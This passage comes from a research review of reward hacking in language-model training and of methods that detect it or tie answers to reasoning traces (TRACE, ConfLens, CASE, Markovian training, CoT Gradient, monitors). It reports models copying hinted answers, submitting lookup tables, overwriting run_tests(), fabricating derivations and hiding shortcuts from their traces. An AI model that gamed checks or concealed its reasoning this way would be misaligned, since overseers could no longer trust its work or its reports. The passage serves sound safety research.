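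Readers did better when the shortcut required a calculation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced some printed answers with small calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The models took longer to learn the shortcut but ended with nearly the same reward, and they had to write the calculation in the trace, where readers could see it.

A high TRACE score means the model could have earned the reward without most of its trace. This is true of both silent shortcuts and fabricated derivations, so TRACE can detect fabrications that mediation allows. The score doesn't distinguish between them, because forcing an early answer shows what the model can do with part of its trace but not how it uses the whole trace.

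The method also has several failure cases:

- On multiple-choice questions and true-or-false puzzles, a model can often guess from the options, so it relies less on its trace even when the prompt contains no hint.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer gets a high score for honest work.
- If the model already exploits hints before training, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses later cases.
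- A 1.5-billion-parameter model that earned reward for any program containing the word "else" stopped writing traces altogether, which left nothing to cut.

If the score were used as a penalty in training, it might stop detecting shortcuts. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model would learn to give the shortcut answer only after a full reasoning trace, but they did not test this.

They also claim that TRACE can uncover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the printed answers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this result is little evidence that TRACE can uncover loopholes nobody suspects.

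TRACE needs the training checker and several sampled answers at each cut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfLens, a method that needs neither. ConfLens also forces an answer after each step of reasoning, but it uses only the probabilities for the answer's first token. If these probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens early in the trace, the model has probably settled on its answer already. On mathematics with printed answers, ConfLens and TRACE both reached an F1 of 0.90 for one 3-billion-parameter model. On code, ConfLens scored 0.75 and TRACE 0.66. ConfLens took about a third of a second per mathematics problem, while TRACE took almost four seconds. ConfLens still needs labelled examples to set its threshold, and an easy problem can presumably produce early confidence without any shortcut.

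Asking the model directly did not work as a way to detect shortcuts. When the prompt contained a professor's suggestion, Zhang and colleagues asked the model partway through its reasoning whether its answer would pass. The model was usually less confident that its answer would pass on shortcut responses than on honest ones, so this measure ranked a shortcut response above an honest one only 28% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

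*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) detects hacks by calculating how training on each response would change a small set of weights added to the model. It compresses that change into a short vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A judge, which in the experiments was a strong language model, then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. The F1 was about 0.8 on code and on law-school logic questions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. However, GPT-5 labeled the logic responses by judging their reasoning, so that result concerns flawed reasoning more than a known shortcut. Detection gets worse when more than 90% of responses are hacks, because the clustering tends to split the data more evenly than that.

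They also used the fingerprints to choose honest-looking responses for further training. On mathematics, accuracy that did not depend on the printed answer rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. Choosing responses at random gave 32.0%, and a model trained without printed answers reached 48.4%. Accuracy with the printed answer present also rose, from 42.0% to 45.7%, so the model became better at solving problems but did not clearly stop using the shortcut.

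### Judges that reward form

A developer who wants to reward sound reasoning needs a judge that can recognise it. A judge that checks each step for errors will overlook a shortcut carried out correctly, such as a numerical search that replaces the derivation a problem was meant to test. When Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on correct answers, it rejected 85% of the hacks but also 53% of the honest solutions, mostly for minor errors.

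Reward models trained on human preferences can also give higher scores to answers that are long and well formatted, according to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues. A fabricated derivation can have both of these features.

Zhang and colleagues tested two leading reward models on equal numbers of right and wrong responses, half of each relying on a printed answer. Among the responses the reward models accepted, the share that were right exceeded the share that were honest (not reliant on the printed answer) by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code. The experiment shows that the reward models couldn't reliably screen out shortcut responses by their text. The paper concludes that plausible shortcut reasoning misleads reward models, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. A judge that recognised right answers perfectly but ignored shortcuts would accept all the right answers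 and no others, and since only half of these would be honest, the gap would be 50 points. Adding a one-sentence warning to each response that ConfLens flagged increased the honest share of accepted responses.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the reward models' input and found that the scores for the solutions changed little. This suggests that the scores depend largely on whether a solution is internally consistent, not on whether it answers the question. Solutions often restate the problem, so deleting the question doesn't always remove the information a reward model needs. But a reward model that makes so little use of the prompt is also unlikely to detect when the prompt already contains the answer.

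## Training experiments in which the answer must come from the reasoning

A developer who can't recognise sound reasoning can still restrict what the model reads when it answers. Markovian training, by Viteri and colleagues, does this by deleting the question once the model has written its reasoning trace, so the answer can depend only on the words of the trace. CASE (causal alignment and structural enforcement), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, leaves the question in place but stops the model from reading it directly when it answers, so the answer can still depend on more than those words.

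### Answering after the question is gone

An ordinary model gives a trace and an answer with probability Pr(C | P) × Pr(A | P, C). Markovian training drops the prompt from the second factor:

Pr(C, A | P) = Pr(C | P) × Pr(A | C)

A single network reads the question and writes a trace of limited length. It then predicts the answer in a new context that contains only the trace.

The reward compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let A\* be the right answer, π the model in training and π′ the frozen copy, which writes its own trace C′ for the same question:

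R = ln π(A\* | C) − ln π′(A\* | C′)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after reading its trace, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.08. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several different traces for one question.
2. The frozen copy writes a single trace for it.
3. With the question deleted, the algorithm computes the log-probability of the right answer after each trace and subtracts the frozen copy's figure.
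4. It subtracts the average over the group and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.
5. It changes the weights to make the better traces more probable and to make the right answer more probable after each trace. A penalty keeps the traces close to what the frozen copy would write.

The reward here includes the model's own prediction, whereas in most reinforcement learning it is a fixed number. Training can therefore improve how the model reads a trace as well as how it writes one. The frozen copy's figure is the same for every trace in the group, so step 4 cancels it. It affects the reported reward but not the update.

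One task was to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. In the paper's example, the frozen model used up its trace giving advice on how to add, while the trained model kept a running total and correctly ended with "683 + 78 = 761".

### The accuracy cost of deleting the question

Viteri and colleagues compared the method with a model trained the same way but allowed to see the question when answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

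| Task | Trace limit (tokens) | Before training | Trained, question deleted | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

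The paper reports that deletion lowers scores by 3 to 4 points on average. The loss is 13.2 points on MMLU and 6.2 on GSM8K, while the differences on the other three tasks are within the margins of error. A plausible reason for the loss on MMLU is that the answers to exam questions often depend on the exact wording of the question and options, which a short trace cannot fully reproduce.

It is unclear how much of the loss comes from deletion itself, because other versions of the training recipe did better on some of these tasks. Without the step that trains the model to read its traces, accuracy on GSM8K was 62.2%, about one point below the model that could see the question. A version without the normalisation in step 4 reached 62.8% on MMLU. Neither version was better on every task, and choosing the best recipe for each task after seeing the results would overstate how well the method works.

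Part of the gain over the untrained model came from learning to reach an answer within the token limit. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. With Qwen3 4B, the method raised accuracy from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the sums.

### Corrupted traces and borrowed traces

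To test whether the answers depended on the traces, Viteri and colleagues damaged the traces of both trained models. They deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end, each time affecting between 20% and 100% of the trace. The model that answered without seeing the question usually lost more accuracy than the other. The extra loss averaged 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

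Much of this difference follows from the set-up. When the whole trace is deleted, the constrained model has nothing to answer from, while the other still has the question. The test confirms that the constraint was in force, but it doesn't show that the trace contained a derivation, because deleting a bare answer would do as much damage.

The sums were the exception, because there the model that could see the question lost 1.5 points more than the model that could not. Replacing 20% of the characters turned about half of both models' right answers into wrong ones. Neither model could add fifteen numbers without its running total, so both needed the trace, whether or not they could see the question.

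Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and smaller GPT-2. As training went on, the traces made the right answer more probable for these models too. GPT-2 could hardly understand a sophisticated private code, so this is good evidence that the traces help through their ordinary meaning. It is weaker evidence that they contain reasoning, because a trace that only said "the answer is 108" would also help GPT-2.

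### When a trace has to contain reasoning

The reward does not require a derivation, but Viteri and colleagues expect the model to write one because the trace's length is limited, the model can do only limited computation before writing it, and unnatural text incurs a penalty.

The limit on length prevents the model from storing its whole prediction in the trace only when the trace is shorter than the text it must predict. The trace was shorter in an experiment with Wikipedia articles, where the model read 200 tokens, wrote a trace of 50 and predicted the next 100 tokens of the article. In the paper's example, the trained model used the trace to summarise the passage, which is useful compression but involves little argument. On the question sets, the answer is far shorter than the trace, so the model could easily store it there.

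The argument from computation is stronger, but only for some tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't finish it while reading the question and has to continue in the trace. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. They prove that replacing the trace with text that doesn't depend on the original's content, such as a row of dots, keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling, however the model was trained.

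One of their tasks is to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. The ceiling on this task is no better than guessing among the 60 possible results. Small transformers that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the trace was erased. On the competition problems in MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the trace lowered open reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The ceiling for those problems is unknown, so these results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. The theorem requires only that the trace have content the answer uses, so the trace doesn't have to be readable or honest.

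For many questions, the answer does not have to come from the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activity of five small models just before the first word of their reasoning, and used it to predict each model's final yes-or-no answer. When the models judged whether a social act is acceptable, the prediction was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", so 0.5 is guessing.) On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

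Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the other answer while the models wrote. In one case, a model made up a premise to support that answer, writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The intervention was artificial, but it shows how readily a model can invent a derivation once something other than its reasoning has influenced the answer.

Some of Viteri and colleagues' results suggest that ARC-Challenge questions also need little reasoning in the trace. Cutting tokens from the start of its traces made the model without the question lose 43.9 points more than the comparison model, while cutting them from the end made it lose only 6.9 points more. This is what one would expect if the answer appeared in the first few words of the traces and the explanation came afterwards. On GSM8K the pattern was reversed, with extra losses of 4.4 points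 for cuts at the start and 10.5 for cuts at the end, which is consistent with a derivation that ends with its result.

The penalty for unnatural text adds little, because neither a plainly stated answer nor a code hidden in ordinary wording needs strange text.

### Four training sets and a mask

CASE uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given text and earns no reward. It targets mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what students can tell about two fossils just by looking at them. A model trained by an earlier method writes that the fossils' layers show relative age and not exact age, then chooses "the exact age of the fossils".

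Wang, Yao and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write traces for each question, and kept those that reached the right answer. They built four training sets from these traces, three of which correspond roughly to the properties Jia and colleagues want from a trace.

| Training set | Prompt | Trace | Answer the model learns to give | Related property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Leads to the right answer | Right answer | None in particular |
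| Counterfactual trace | Original | Argues for a different answer | That different answer | Necessity |
| Biased prompt | Original plus a hint at a wrong answer | Leads to the right answer | Right answer | Completeness |
| Empty prompt | Question removed | Leads to the right answer | Right answer | Sufficiency |

Let C′ and A′ be the counterfactual trace and its answer, and P′ the biased prompt. The training loss is the average over the data of

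−ln Pr(C | P) − ln Pr(A | P, C) − ln Pr(A′ | P, C′) − ln Pr(A | P′, C) − ln Pr(A | no question, C)

The first two terms come from the standard set, and each other term comes from one of the remaining sets. Only the first term trains the model to write traces, so the model learns to follow a counterfactual argument without learning to produce one.

Wang, Yao and colleagues connect these terms to information measures. They prove, for example, that lowering the last term raises a lower bound on I(C; A), the information the trace gives about the answer. But I(C; A) here is a property of the training data, so training the model doesn't change it. A lower loss means the model predicts the data's answers better from the data's traces. Experiments are needed to test whether the model's own answers depend on its own traces.

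After fine-tuning, the model can still read the question when it answers, so CASE adds a mask at that stage. In a transformer, attention lets each token position draw on the internal states of earlier positions at each layer, giving some more weight than others. The mask sets the weights from answer positions to question positions to zero in every layer. It leaves multiple-choice options visible because the model still has to match its reasoning to the answer format. On true-or-false questions, it covers only 80% of the question's tokens.

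### How CASE measures faithfulness

The paper uses four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Filler tokens is the share of answers that change when a row of dots replaces the trace.
- Early answering reflects how much of the trace the model needs before it settles on its final answer.
- The indirect effect is the share of answers that change when a trace arguing for another answer replaces the original.
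- The direct effect is the share that change when a different question replaces the original and the trace stays the same. Lower is better here.

The overall score is the fourth root of

filler tokens × early answering × indirect effect × (1 − direct effect)

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions. CASE had the best overall score in all twelve combinations of model and test. Its relative gain over the best competing method in each combination averaged 37% but varied widely. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 66% on ARC-Challenge (0.611 against 0.369) and 8% on LogiQA (0.708 against 0.657).

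Average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the most accurate competitor in each combination, so CASE as a whole had no overall cost. To see what each part contributed, one can average the paper's results for the two parts separately over the twelve combinations:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Direct effect | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
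| Training only | 74.9 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Mask only | 69.4 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Training and mask | 74.9 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Training accounts for the accuracy, and the mask accounts for most of the faithfulness score. Without training, the mask lowered accuracy by about a point on average, and by as much as 6.2 points for the DeepSeek model on ARC-Challenge. In trained models, adding the mask lowered accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations, by at most 2.4 points, and raised it in three.

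The mask's large effect on the filler test is partly automatic, because a model that can see neither the question nor the trace has to guess, and guessing changes answers. On StrategyQA, a random guess between true and false would change about half of the answers, but the filler score for Qwen3-8B was 0.998, so many of the changed answers were probably not valid. The direct effect is more informative. CASE reduced it in ten combinations, to below 0.05 on both ARC tests. On StrategyQA it rose for two of the three models, from 0.38 to 0.48 for Llama and from 0.20 to 0.37 for Qwen. This rise is not visible in the overall score because the filler and early-answering scores rose at the same time.

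### What the mask lets through

A model can still see the prompt when it computes its internal states for the trace. The state at each word can therefore hold information about the question that the word does not express, and the mask lets the model use these states when it writes the answer. In the arithmetic task, the trace might contain only the words "working through the expression gives the result". If the state at "result" holds the professor's number, the model can use that number in its answer even though it appears nowhere in the trace.

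Let H stand for the states at the trace's positions. The mask ensures that

Pr(A | P, H) = Pr(A | H)

which is weaker than mediation by the text, Pr(A | P, C) = Pr(A | C). Wang, Yao and colleagues say so themselves. They count information in H as passing through the trace, and rely on the tests with altered traces to show whether the words matter. For someone who monitors the words alone, information that travels only in H is a bypass.

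Other researchers have built useful systems on this route. To shorten long prompts, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, placed a special "gist" token after the instruction and trained models with a mask that kept all later tokens from reading the instruction. The gist token is always the same symbol, so its text gives no information about the instruction, but its internal states carried nearly all of it. On instructions that a 7-billion-parameter model had not seen in training, ChatGPT preferred its outputs to those of an unmasked model in 49.7% of comparisons, where 50% means equal quality. A model that received no instruction won 25.4%. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to long documents by placing gist tokens at the end of each sentence. The model was trained only to predict the next token,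 so the route can develop without a special reward.

The danger is more limited with CASE, which doesn't apply its mask during training and so doesn't teach the model to store the question in the trace's states. But models may do some of this without being taught. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless filler before the answer raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 points, even though the filler was the same for every question.

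CASE's own results also suggest some leakage. Wang, Yao and colleagues varied the share of each StrategyQA question that the mask covered. With the whole question masked, replacing it with a different question still changed 65% of Llama's answers, even though the trace kept the same words. Some answers would change anyway because sampling is random. But two answers to the same true-or-false question can differ only if one is wrong, and the model was right 71.4% of the time in this condition, so chance could account for changes in at most about 57% of answers. The remaining changes most likely occurred because information about the new question reached the answer through the trace's states. The paper attributes the high figure to the difficulty of keeping a true-or-false decision stable once the proposition is hidden. That may explain why the answers were so easy to change, but it doesn't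 explain how the new question could affect them.

### Masking compared with deletion

Deleting the prompt and having the model reread its trace from the beginning would close this route, since the model would compute new states from the words alone. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on Llama after the same fine-tuning. They report lower accuracy and faithfulness with deletion than with masking. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 93.8% with deletion and 94.4% with masking, and the overall faithfulness score was 0.374 with deletion and 0.646 with masking. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 85.6% with deletion and 86.8% with masking, and the faithfulness score was 0.444 with deletion and 0.650 with masking.

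The accuracy differences are only three and six questions out of 500, too few to tell the methods apart. The faithfulness scores are hard to reconcile with deletion of the question. If the model received only the trace, replacing the deleted question could change its answer only by chance. At 93.8% accuracy, chance could change at most 12.4% of the answers, but the reported direct effect on ARC-Easy is 20.2%. And when dots replaced the trace, the model should have had almost nothing to answer from, yet it kept its original answer 63% of the time. Some of the question was probably still in the model's input, so these tests provide little evidence about strict deletion.

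Wang, Yao and colleagues say masking has an advantage because it preserves states formed with the question in view. This is a reasonable explanation for higher accuracy, since a trace may refer to "the second option" or leave out a quantity given in the question, and the original states can fill the gap. But the same states can also carry the professor's guess. Developers who apply a mask only during the training update face a similar problem if the trace's states were computed with the prompt visible.

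A model can also learn not to need the states. In Markovian training, a trace that leaves out a necessary quantity earns a low reward, so the model learns to write traces that make sense without the question. CASE trained its model to answer from a trace without the question, but not to write traces for that purpose.

### No reward to hack

Neither study gave the model a reward it could hack. Viteri and colleagues rewarded the probability of the reference answer on ordinary question sets and planted no shortcut in the prompts. CASE used no reward. The hint in its biased prompts, "An MIT professor believes the answer is…", always named a wrong option, so the model learned to disregard it. By contrast, in reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task, the professor's answer is right three times out of four, so training would reinforce following the hint.

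Deleting the question would not change this. When the professor's guess is right, a trace that repeats it makes the reference answer more probable than one that reaches a wrong answer through an arithmetic error, so Markovian training would reward the model for repeating the guess.

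## Training experiments in which the reward can be hacked

Jia and colleagues trained models on tasks where a shortcut could earn the reward, so their experiments are the most direct test of whether mediation protects against reward hacking. Their methods usually made the shortcut visible in the reasoning trace, but in the code-repair task the models kept using it. Other methods have reduced hacking to nearly zero, though not by routing the answer through the trace.

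### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues change only the step of GRPO that updates the weights. Whenever the model writes a response, during training or afterwards, its answer can still draw directly on the prompt. Their methods can therefore discourage the model from bypassing its reasoning but can't prevent it.

The update mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm computes the loss. CASE applies a similar mask when the model answers. With the update mask, the model writes its answers unmasked, so the algorithm adjusts a slightly different computation from the one that earned the reward.

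The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. The answer tokens can still attend to the prompt during the update, but no gradient flows back through those attention links, so training doesn't directly strengthen them. It also doesn't weaken the links the model already has.

CoT Gradient restricts which token positions can change the weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and an ordinary update adds up contributions from all of them. Let X be the input to a layer, W its weights and b a constant, and let m be 1 at the trace's positions and 0 elsewhere. The layer then computes

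Y = (m × X)W + ((1 − m) × X)sg(W) + b

where sg(W) is a copy of the weights that the update treats as fixed. The output is the same as usual, but only the computation at the trace's positions contributes directly to the change in W. The answer still counts, because its loss sends a signal back through the trace. OM-GRPO, by contrast, drops the answer's loss altogether.

The fourth method, FACT (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training), doesn't block any path. It works out which small change to the prompt's internal representation would most increase the loss, makes that change, and trains the model on the disturbed version:

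change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The constant ε sets the size of the disturbance and was 0.05 in most experiments. The disturbance is meant to make features of the prompt, such as the professor's number, less reliable as a direct source for the answer.

### Measuring which route the answer took

Besides the reference model's uncertainty about the answer, which measures sufficiency, Jia and colleagues use two families of measures for completeness and necessity.

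One family compares the model's answers with and without part of its input. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q), which is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p and is zero when the two distributions match:

KL-DE = D(Pr(A | P, C) ‖ Pr(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(Pr(A | P, C) ‖ Pr(A | P))

KL-DE measures how far the answer shifts when a mask hides the prompt from it, so a low value should mean that the prompt has little direct effect on the answer. KL-Nec measures the shift when a mask hides the trace, so a high value should mean that the answer depends on the trace.

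The other family uses gradients. For each token, let g be the size of the change in the answer's loss per small change in the token's representation. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total g over all tokens, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. If g adds up to 30 over the prompt's tokens, 50 over the trace's and 20 over the answer's, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.5.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues used difficult science questions with an added hint, keeping only those where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on KL-Nec because hiding the trace shifted its answers less.

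This may be because the hint is still in the prompt when the trace is hidden. A model that openly follows a hint in its trace may also follow it without a trace, so its answer barely changes. KL-Nec then shows that the model could give much the same answer without the trace, but not that it ignored the trace when it had one.

KL-DE fails in a different way, when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose the model gives 42 a probability close to 1 when it sees everything. If hiding the prompt lowers that probability to one in a thousand, KL-DE is about 6.9. If the probability falls to one in a million, KL-DE is about 13.8, twice as large, even though the model would no longer answer 42 in either case. On a model trained for code repair, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE varied irregularly with the model's uncertainty, while Grad-DE varied smoothly. They therefore rely mainly on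 the gradient measures and use the KL measures as a rough substitute when a model's weights are unavailable.

The gradient measures have been tested only on ranking two models, and a random ranking would be right half the time. They also depend on the trace's length, because they sum contributions from every token. In the example above, a trace twice as long with the same g per token would lower Grad-DE from 0.3 to 0.2 and raise Grad-Nec from 0.5 to 0.67, even if the model used the prompt exactly as before. Jia and colleagues call their measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

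### Arithmetic with the professor's guess

The arithmetic experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, and rewarded only the right number.

Under ordinary GRPO, overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, the level the model would reach by copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses increasingly often during training, while few of its traces contained the guessed number. Singhal and Kumar produced a more extreme case in *Believe it or Not* by using GRPO to train the same model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. The model reached 98% accuracy with hints and 38% without them, and its traces never mentioned a hint.

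All four of Jia and colleagues' methods substantially raised the share of traces containing the guess. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it reduced the use of the shortcut as well as exposing it. Such an improvement raises the reward only slightly, because wrong guesses appear on only a quarter of prompts. A gain of ten percentage points on those prompts adds 2.5 points to overall accuracy.

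The share of traces containing the professor's guess is a loose measure of disclosure, because it also counts honest derivations when the guess is right and all fabricated derivations, whose invented steps end in the guess. Some of the increase could come from either kind of derivation.

A further test shows more directly that the written number mattered. Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random, and measured how far the answer distribution moved:

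score = (shift from trace − shift from prompt) / (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

The score runs from −1, when only the number in the prompt affects the answer, to 1, when only the number in the trace does. It fell steadily below zero under ordinary GRPO. With CoT Gradient and both masks it stayed near zero or above, and with FACT it improved less consistently. So besides adding the number to the text, these methods made the answer rely more on the trace, relative to the prompt, than it did under GRPO. But a score near zero means that the answer responds about equally to both copies of the number, so the prompt still affected the answer directly.

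None of the methods rewards a trace for containing the professor's number, but Shen and colleagues' analysis suggests why such traces become more common. While the answer ignores the trace, every trace has the same expected reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Once the answer follows the trace, a trace that contains the professor's number gets a higher reward on average than a failed derivation, so training makes such traces more common. On this account, the model writes the number down because doing so now lets it use the number to get the reward.

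The update mask might also inadvertently teach a model to keep the guess in the trace's internal states without writing it, because the mask applies during training. Mu and colleagues also applied a mask during training, which taught models to store an instruction in the internal states of a gist token. The test with altered numbers is some evidence against this, because altering only the written number did change the answer.

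### Code repair under visible tests

Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the code-repair task, where only the visible tests affect the reward, then repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter version.

The smaller model's pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100% under every method, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. Lookup tables also became more common during training under every method. None of the four changes to the update prevented this form of hacking.

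Under ordinary GRPO and the gradient mask, traces almost never contained the lookup table, even though the final programs often did. Traces contained it much more often under CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT. CoT Gradient was the most stable. When a language model, rather than a pattern-matching rule, judged the traces, it found that almost all CoT Gradient responses that used a lookup table disclosed it. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same differences between methods.

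The gradient mask failed here, although it had raised mentions of the guess in arithmetic. Evidently, withholding reinforcement from the direct path doesn't always make a model put its shortcut in the trace. The mask may have failed because the model could already read the tests directly, and the mask leaves that ability intact.

Examples from the grid-matching problem show what disclosure means in practice. The model trained by ordinary GRPO repeats complaints about unhandled inputs such as an empty list, proposes a sliding window to compare the grids, and then submits a lookup table. A trace from one of the three more transparent methods correctly points out that the program misreads the dimensions and loops over the wrong ranges, then gives the lookup table as "a corrected version". The shortcut is visible in the code, but someone who read only the prose would be misled into thinking it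 was a repair.

In this task, a reader also learns little from the trace that isn't already in the answer. The submitted program contains the lookup table, and Jia and colleagues' own pattern-matching rule finds it there. A trace that exposes the hack is more useful when the answer doesn't show how it was produced, as with a bare number in the arithmetic task, or when a program is too long for anyone to check in full.

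### Hints that appear only after training

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a shortcut that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with an ordinary reward for correct answers and no hints. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared only ordinary GRPO and CoT Gradient. They left out both masks, which were impractical for responses of up to 10,000 tokens because they rule out an efficient way of computing attention and their memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

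CoT Gradient did not lower accuracy on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as it did under ordinary GRPO. When the model followed a wrong hint under ordinary GRPO, it acknowledged the hint in its trace less often as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the rate of open acknowledgement stayed stable, and about 90% of the traces for hint-following answers reflected the hint at least implicitly.

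This is encouraging because nothing in training referred to hints, so the model can't have learned to mention them as a habit of the task. But it doesn't test a hackable reward, since no shortcut was available during training. CoT Gradient also reduced hint-following in the arithmetic task but not here, and the experiments can't show why, because the tasks, the models and the presence of hints in training all differ. The reduction may be specific to one small model on one simple task.

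### What exposure is worth

A method that exposes a hack without preventing it changes what someone could learn from the trace, but users still receive the same program or answer. In the code-repair task, the model with the most transparent traces still failed about two-thirds of the hidden tests.

Exposing a shortcut in the traces therefore helps only if a person or a monitoring program reads them, recognises the shortcut and acts on it. The best response is usually to fix the task, such as by removing the professor's line or adding more tests to the reward. Penalising traces in which the model admits to a shortcut is riskier, because the model can recover the lost reward by fabricating a derivation.

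Traces also have to stay informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information there. Jia and colleagues trained models of at most 12 billion parameters and caution that models may learn forms of obfuscation that the study's evaluations don't cover.

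### Holding the model's reading of the prompt in place

Some interventions reduce hacking itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* introduces one of them, prompt KL regularisation, which adds a single term to the training loss. Like CoT Gradient, it changes neither the reward nor the task.

A language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position, including those in the prompt. Prompt KL regularisation penalises divergence from the reference model's distributions on the prompt's tokens, but doesn't restrict the response. The aim is to keep training from changing how the model represents the task.

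On three tasks of different sizes, hack rates stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the true goal was the same or better. Two other experiments support the idea that hacking begins with how the model processes the prompt. Steering the model's activations on the prompt gave a better tradeoff between low hacking and high accuracy than steering them during the response. Swapping the prompt's activations between models could transfer hacking from one model to another or reduce it.

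The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning does the reverse and restricts the response. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that this can't favour honest answers over hacks that earn the same reward. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of response y to some prompt, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

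where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a hack and an honest solution both earn a reward of 1, they are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays what it was in the original model. Suppose that on a hard problem the original model gives an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and a hack nine times. At the optimum, hacks make up nine-tenths of the rewarded responses, however strong the penalty is.

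That proof doesn't apply to a penalty on the prompt, but the prompt penalty has no comparable guarantee. In principle, a model could hack in every response and incur no penalty, as long as its predictions on the prompt stayed the same. The method presumably works because one network both reads the prompt and writes the response, so learning to hack tends to change the predictions on the prompt too. How reliably this happens, especially in larger models, has to be tested by experiment.

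The method also does not directly affect mediation, because it acts on the prompt's representation, which feeds both the path through the trace and the direct path to the answer. A model trained this way could solve a problem honestly in its internal computation and write a trace that did not affect the answer.

### Monitors that penalise or discard hacks

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several interventions in one open environment. Qwen3-4B writes solutions to medium and hard programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks them. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention that the model can replace it. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that version overwrites the real one, so a wrong solution can pass an empty test.

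The original model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. In training it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end it hacked on 79% of evaluation problems, and in another 14% of cases it gave a correct solution but still replaced the test function. Its replacement tests ranged from functions that returned immediately to sets of wrong test cases that matched its own faulty solution. Training without the loophole left hacking at about zero.

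The benchmark uses a monitor to flag hacks during training, then either penalizes the flagged response by reducing its reward or screens it out of the update so that the model learns nothing from it. With a perfect monitor, which has access to the true tests, the penalty kept hacking at about zero and screening left it at 0.9%.

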